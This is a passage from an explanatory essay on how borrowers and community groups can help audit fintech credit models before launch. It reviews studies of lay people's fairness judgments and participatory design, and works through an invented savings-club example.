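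Even these figures may overstate the experts' performance, because people don't report every failure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that sudden, newsworthy harms are more likely to be reported than slow or private ones. A wrongly refused loan is a private harm, so it may go unreported.

Lists of risks can also become a formality. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined the documentation of about 460,000 AI models of all kinds. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The risks that developers described, such as bias and technical limitations, accounted for more than half of the harms in a public incident database. But developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which depend on what people do with a model.

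A second group can find risks that the first misses. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, asked two matched groups of five staff to look for risks in the same clinic for patients on blood thinners. One group used a version of FMEA and listed 72 risks in six hours. The other asked "what if?" at each step and listed 61 in two hours. Each list contained only about a third of the risks on the other. Since the second group found about a third of the first group's risks, it probably found about a third of all the risks, so Potts and colleagues estimated that the clinic had about 190. The true number may be higher, since both groups were likely to notice the obvious risks.

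A lender could copy this by having two groups list possible failures separately and then compare their lists. A small overlap would suggest that many failures remain unlisted. But two groups can also miss the same failures. Both of the clinic's groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only what the clinic controlled, and both largely missed problems in communication with other health services. Earlier work had found that patients' understanding of their treatment was central to safety. One group raised the subject but set it aside because it didn't fit the method, and the other didn't record it. The groups consisted of pharmacists, administrators and software developers, with no patients.

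## What do borrowers and community groups notice that specialists miss, and does it change the model?

Members of the public who examined credit models in research studies objected to features that the law doesn't protect and that fairness researchers usually ignore, such as whether an applicant has a telephone. Borrowers can probably also explain bank statement entries that software miscategorizes, though none of these studies measured how many such errors they catch. Using people's feedback doesn't reliably make a model fairer. When researchers changed models to reflect it, the gap in approvals between groups narrowed in one study, barely moved in a second and mostly widened in a third. None of the studies reports a lender that tried this before launching a model built on alternative data.

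### From consultation to a veto

In participatory design, the people affected by a system help define its problem, data or rules. The practice began in workplace labor organizing as a way to share power more equally between designers and the people who had to live with their systems. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on this and eight other traditions to describe four degrees of participation.

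Imagine that Ruth, the home health aide, belongs to a savings club. Ten friends each pay in $200 a month, and each month a different member takes the whole $2,000. A lender's software counts her payments as spending.

| Degree | What club members could do about it |
|---|---|
| Consult | Tell the lender that the payments are savings |
| Include | Discuss the lender's own ideas for treating them differently |
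| Collaborate | Write a new rule together with the lender's data scientists |
| Own | Decide what the exercise examines, how it runs and what the lender does with the results |

Club members with a veto can stop the lender from using a feature even if they had no part in designing it. But they can veto only what the lender proposes, so a veto wouldn't help them get a new feature added.

Most participatory AI projects go little further than consulting people. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Every project let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds, and eight let them shape the system's purpose. None let participants decide against using AI, though a project that dropped AI at its participants' request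 probably wouldn't have appeared in the review.

### A workshop before launch

No single study covers every step of a pre-launch exercise, but together they tried out most of them.

*Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) recommends workshops of three to six people, with separate workshops for groups whose needs differ. A lender that plans to score bank statements might hold one for home health aides, one for gig workers and one for people it has refused. Its customer list contains only people it has approved, so it would also need to recruit through unions, tenants' associations or credit counselors.

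It should pay them properly. In the British studies, participants received roughly £8 to £10 an hour, often as a shopping voucher. That may be enough to attract a student with a free afternoon, but an aide who gives up a shift loses her wages and may need childcare.

Next, participants need to understand what the model uses. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, gave people a sheet that described all 20 features of a credit model in everyday language, and showed them sample applicants with the model's prediction and the true credit rating for each. A sheet listing the 1,976 features that Zhao and Cochran built would be too long to read, so a lender would have to group them under headings such as "how regular your income looks" and give an example of each.

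Stumpf and colleagues used invented loan applications to prompt discussion. Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score, gets a small loan for a used car. Jennifer Clary's details are very similar, but the bank refuses her. A lender could prepare a pair like this for each group of features. For example, two applicants' statements could differ only in a monthly payment of $200 to a friend.

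Then the lender collects stories by asking each participant when a number would be wrong about her or someone she knows. It has to ask about personal experience directly, because people don't always volunteer it. Of the 18 people in Luo and Ghanta's study, 13 thought about biases that others might face, while only five drew on their own disadvantages. One of the five said they had previously been refused because they were an immigrant.

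A story becomes useful to a modeler once it makes a claim that data could contradict. The remarks below are invented.

| What a participant says | Claim to test | How the lender could test it |
|---|---|---|
| "That $200 isn't spending. It goes to my savings club." | Club members default less often than the model predicts | Compare predicted and actual defaults among past borrowers with such payments |
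| "I take my whole paycheck out in cash so I can see what's left." | A low balance is a weaker warning sign for people who do this | Compare people with equally low balances who do and don't withdraw their pay |
| "I pay my landlord in cash." | Tenants with paper receipts repay as well as tenants with a rent record | Collect receipts from a sample of new borrowers and follow their loans |
| "I gave up when the app asked for my bank password." | The people who stop there include many good borrowers | Count who stops at that screen, and offer some of them another way to apply |

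The fourth remark is the sort that specialists easily miss, because people who gave up don't appear in any loan data.

For the savings club, suppose the lender finds 400 past borrowers with payments like Ruth's. Its model predicted that 24 of them (6%) would default, but only 12 (3%) did. The true default rate is plausibly between about 1.6% and 5.2%, so the model's prediction was almost certainly too high.

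The correction could affect whether Ruth gets a loan. With the invented weights used earlier, her predicted risk was 5.2%, too high for a cautious lender with a 3% cut-off. If she has paid into the club for eight months and hasn't yet had her turn, her actual monthly spending is $200 lower and her actual savings are $1,600 higher. Her expense-to-income ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.86, her savings cover 1.18 months of spending instead of 0.5, and her predicted risk falls to about 2.8%.

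Finally, the lender tells participants what it tested, what it found and what it changed, and asks them to check the correction. A participant might then point out that a member who took the $2,000 in the first month still owes the club $1,800. For her, the same monthly payments are more like repaying a debt than saving, so the lender's new rule would understate her risk. However, fewer than a quarter of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed went back to the same people.

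### The features people objected to

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without expertise in AI for individual sessions of nearly two hours. Each participant chose which features of a credit model to check for unfairness, picked a test for each and set a limit on how much unfairness to accept. The researchers analyzed the choices of 26 participants and excluded the other four, who cared whether the model used the right information to judge ability to repay rather than how its results differed between groups. Many lenders would agree with those four, so the published results probably overstate how much the public's views differ from lenders'.

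The study used the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. Researchers who test this dataset for fairness usually look at age, sex and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Participants chose an average of about six features. Sex and foreign worker status came first, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people chose the telephone feature, 12 chose the number of dependents and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. The loan amount was the only feature nobody chose.

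The telephone feature records whether applicants have a phone registered in their own name. One participant called its use "just nonsense". The feature is an older version of a problem with SIM cards, which a husband may have registered for his wife. However, participants mostly objected that such features were irrelevant to credit, or that a lender shouldn't judge people's choices. Those are reasons to question a feature, but they don't show who it harms. To find that out, a facilitator would have to ask who might lack a phone in their own name, and why.

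Luo and Ghanta's participants, who worked with the same dataset, wrote their own definitions of fairness. One wanted the model to give unskilled workers with good credit the same chance of a good rating as other workers with good credit. Another wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25. Researchers using this dataset usually protect only the younger group, even though US credit law gives particular protection to older applicants.

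The German Credit dataset has no bank transactions or device data, so neither group could have noticed misread savings club payments or a borrowed phone. Luo and colleagues call the dataset relatively dated.

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, used data from Home Credit, a consumer lender, that was a little closer to what fintech lenders collect. It included whether applicants had a mobile phone, what day they applied and who came with them. Participants could change how much each feature counted. In the first of two studies, more people changed the weight on car ownership than on any other feature, with 39 people cutting it by an average of 63%. Participants also roughly quadrupled the weight on income and nearly quadrupled the weight on owning property. Taka and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about whether applicants could afford the loan.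 That doesn't obviously explain why they would give property much more weight and cars much less, and the reason can't be determined from the activity logs.

### The tests people prefer, and what gets past them

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) also used the German data in an earlier study of 18 people, *EARN Fairness*. They explained eight fairness tests to each participant and asked for a top three. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first. This test compares approval rates between groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings. Six gave first place, alone or tied, to counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision stay the same if only the applicant's sex or age were different.

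Nobody's first choice was equal approval rates across groups, the standard an adverse impact ratio measures. In the later study of 26 people, nobody chose it for any feature. Lenders and the public therefore seem to start from different tests of fairness.

The fairness measures the public prefers also have weaknesses. The lender in the grocery example has no data on ethnicity, so changing an applicant's ethnicity can't change its decision. It therefore passes the counterfactual test even though it refuses 60% of group G. A more demanding version of the test would also change whatever depends on ethnicity, such as where the person shops, but it would need a causal diagram. One participant in *EARN Fairness* similarly doubted that the test was useful in practice, because changing one characteristic barely changed the model's predictions even though there was a visible difference between age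 groups.

Conditional statistical parity is a better test. The grocery lender fails it if approval rates differ greatly between members of G and other people with the same income, while a lender that relies only on income passes. The test therefore separates the two lenders as most people would probably want, but only if they accept income as a relevant similarity and reject shopping habits. Another participant pointed out that even features such as credit history and employment depend partly on age.

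The most common kind of rule that Luo and Ghanta's participants wrote for themselves was weaker still. Nine of the 18 wanted the lender to leave out certain features, such as sex, foreign worker status or the telephone. Leaving out the telephone might help, but leaving out age does much less than people expect, because Ceccon and colleagues could still identify the youngest applicants in the German data fairly well from the remaining features.

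People also set strict limits. In the study of 26, those who applied the counterfactual test to age would tolerate 6% unfairness on average. The common benchmark for approval rates, a ratio of 0.8, allows a 20% shortfall. These percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Checking a strict limit takes a lot of data. The participants worked with 200 test applicants. If 60 of them were women and the model approved about 70% of applicants, a gap of up to 14 percentage points between women and men could easily be due to chance. A lender that promised to keep the gap below five points would need a much larger sample to check whether it had.

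### Retraining a model on people's opinions

Stumpf and colleagues held workshops with 12 members of the public in the United States, Britain and Japan, and later with loan officers and data scientists at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The workshops led to a screen for inspecting loan decisions, which the researchers drew up between meetings, but not to a new credit model.

The researchers then asked 388 people to use the screen online, with a model trained on 1,000 of the bank's past decisions. The model rejected foreign applicants more often than citizens. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) reports that participants seemed to notice this, and that combining their changes to the model's weights raised the ratio of foreign applicants' approval rate to citizens' from 0.72 to 0.81. This is the most encouraging result, but the task was easier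 than finding a proxy because the data listed nationality. The model also predicted the bank's decisions rather than repayment, so the study can't show whether the newly approved applicants would have been good borrowers.

In Taka and colleagues' first study, 58 people spent 20 minutes marking a model's loan decisions as fair or unfair. In the second, 66 people did much the same but could see how each judgment changed the model. The researchers also retrained the model on everyone's pooled feedback. The table gives the ratio of the lowest group approval rate to the highest. The "judgments only" columns use just the decisions that people marked as unfair.

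| | First study, before | First study, judgments only | Second study, before | Second study, judgments only | Second study, judgments and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

The first study's gains were tiny. In the second, the ratios for sex and age fell even though participants could see them on screen. The second study's test set had only 1,000 applicants, so small changes may be noise, but the fall from 0.68 to 0.53 is large. It may have happened because participants wanted to reward income and property, which young people have less of.

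The participants had little time, and many marked the same applications, sometimes in conflicting ways. A more basic problem is that when somebody marked a refusal as unfair, the researchers added that applicant to the training data as a good borrower, whether or not she would have repaid. The data therefore treated an opinion about fairness as evidence of repayment. If enough people marked refusals as unfair out of sympathy for applicants in trouble, the model would learn to approve loans that those applicants couldn't repay.

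Information about a savings club would instead change how the lender calculates Ruth's spending, but would not change her repayment record. The lender could then check whether predictions for club members improved. None of these studies tried this approach. Their results are a good reason not to train a model directly on people's verdicts, but weak evidence about what would happen if a lender used people's explanations to correct its features.

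### Objections to asking borrowers

Critics can fairly say that the participants don't represent borrowers. Of the 30 people recruited for *I think this is fair*, 29 had at least a bachelor's degree, and only three were over 40. How much this matters depends on what the lender asks participants to do. One savings club member is enough to reveal that the model misreads savings clubs, and the lender can then use its own data to find out how many people are affected. But if participants are choosing between equal approval rates and some other standard, the lender can't assume that the choice of such a small, highly educated group reflects what other borrowers want.

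Replacing borrowers with people who know them makes the problem worse. One interviewee who worked on AI in financial services told Delgado and colleagues about relying on policymakers to summarize what affected users were saying. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held workshops at Kiva, a nonprofit through which people lend as little as $25 to borrowers. The nine participants were all employees, and they discussed which loans Kiva should recommend to lenders, not how to score credit. They raised good points, including one participant's concern that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face would attract lenders, which would be unfair to other borrowers. But no borrower was there to describe what it takes to get such a photograph or how it feels to need one.

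People also disagree. After the individual sessions in *EARN Fairness*, the researchers formed three teams and asked each to agree unanimously on a test. The first team used majority votes until it split three to three. In the second, everyone explained their choices but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. Two people dominated the third team's discussion. All three teams eventually agreed to combine conditional statistical parity with at least one test of how the model treats individuals, though they put the tests in different orders.

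This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the teams could agree by adding another test without giving anything up, whereas a lender that has to pass all the tests may need to approve fewer people or charge more. A better exercise would show participants how each option affects approvals and interest rates. If people still disagree, the lender can publish both views and say which it followed. Participants may never agree on whether a lender should consider marital status, but disagreement is less of an obstacle on factual questions, such as whether a $200 payment goes to a savings club.

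Lenders may object that a workshop would give away trade secrets. Participants need to know what a feature means, but they rarely need to know its weight or how the model combines it with others. Telling them "We look at how often your balance falls below $100" is enough to start a conversation. A lender could also mix in features it doesn't use, if it tells participants that it has. For anything more sensitive, an outside expert could sign a confidentiality agreement and examine the model on the participants' behalf. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for hiding a type of data altogether, since US lenders already have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal.

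A more serious worry is that people could game the process. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a mathematical method for combining the preferences of everyone affected by a decision, but it assumes that people report those preferences honestly. A participant might exaggerate to help her own group. Checking each claim against repayment records limits the effect of such exaggeration. Later applicants could still fake membership of a savings club by sending $200 a month to a friend who returns it. The lender could look for the returned money, and it should keep checking whether people with such payments still repay their loans.

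Sloane and colleagues, whose critique Delgado and colleagues summarize, distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They warn that participation can be extractive, meaning that an organization takes people's knowledge for its own ends. In the savings club case, the lender gains a group of safe customers and gives a voucher to the person who explained the club. Decent pay would help, and so would a say in what the lender does next. Participation is most extractive when customers correct the lender's mistakes one complaint at a time and the lender neither pays them nor fixes the feature.

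The last objection is that consultation often changes nothing. One interviewee admitted to Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than no participation. Delgado and colleagues reply that a token exercise can be worse than none, because it can take the place of a meaningful one. Vineis and colleagues describe a related risk, "participation washing". A lender might cite its workshop to regulators as proof of fairness after ignoring everything participants said.

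### What gives a finding force

The simplest safeguard is for the lender to promise, before the workshop, to respond to each finding in writing by a fixed date, with a test result, a change or a reason for doing neither. This doesn't force the lender to act, but it makes ignoring participants harder to hide.

Conditions for launch, like the phone company's limit on overestimated default rates, are stronger if the lender agrees to them before it sees the results. If the lender sets the limit afterward, it can choose one that the model already meets. Participants can help choose the group and the limit.

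Someone outside the company also needs to see the results, as Upstart's monitor did. But Upstart kept the final decision and refused to give up any accuracy, so this kind of agreement will probably be weakest where a change is expensive.

An investor could close that gap by writing the launch conditions into a loan or funding contract, which it could then enforce. App lenders reportedly feel bound by their investors' growth targets, so they might take a fairness condition just as seriously. A regulator or a state attorney general could put similar terms in a settlement and enforce them.

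Participants' influence also shouldn't end at launch. Vineis and colleagues cite Maas and Inglés, who want affected people to have enforceable power over how an AI system is monitored, adapted and audited. In lending, borrowers might have the right to reopen a finding when circumstances change. For example, if Ruth's savings club moved from bank transfers to a payment app, the lender's software might stop recognizing the club, and its members would probably notice before the lender did.

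A veto makes most sense for questions that data can't settle, such as whether a lender should track where people sleep. It makes less sense for predicting how a change will affect a model, since Taka and colleagues' participants often moved the ratios in the wrong direction. Banning a list of features also wouldn't be enough, because a model can often replace one proxy with another. A borrowers' panel would need the right to see the new model's results for each group and to stop the launch if the gap remained.
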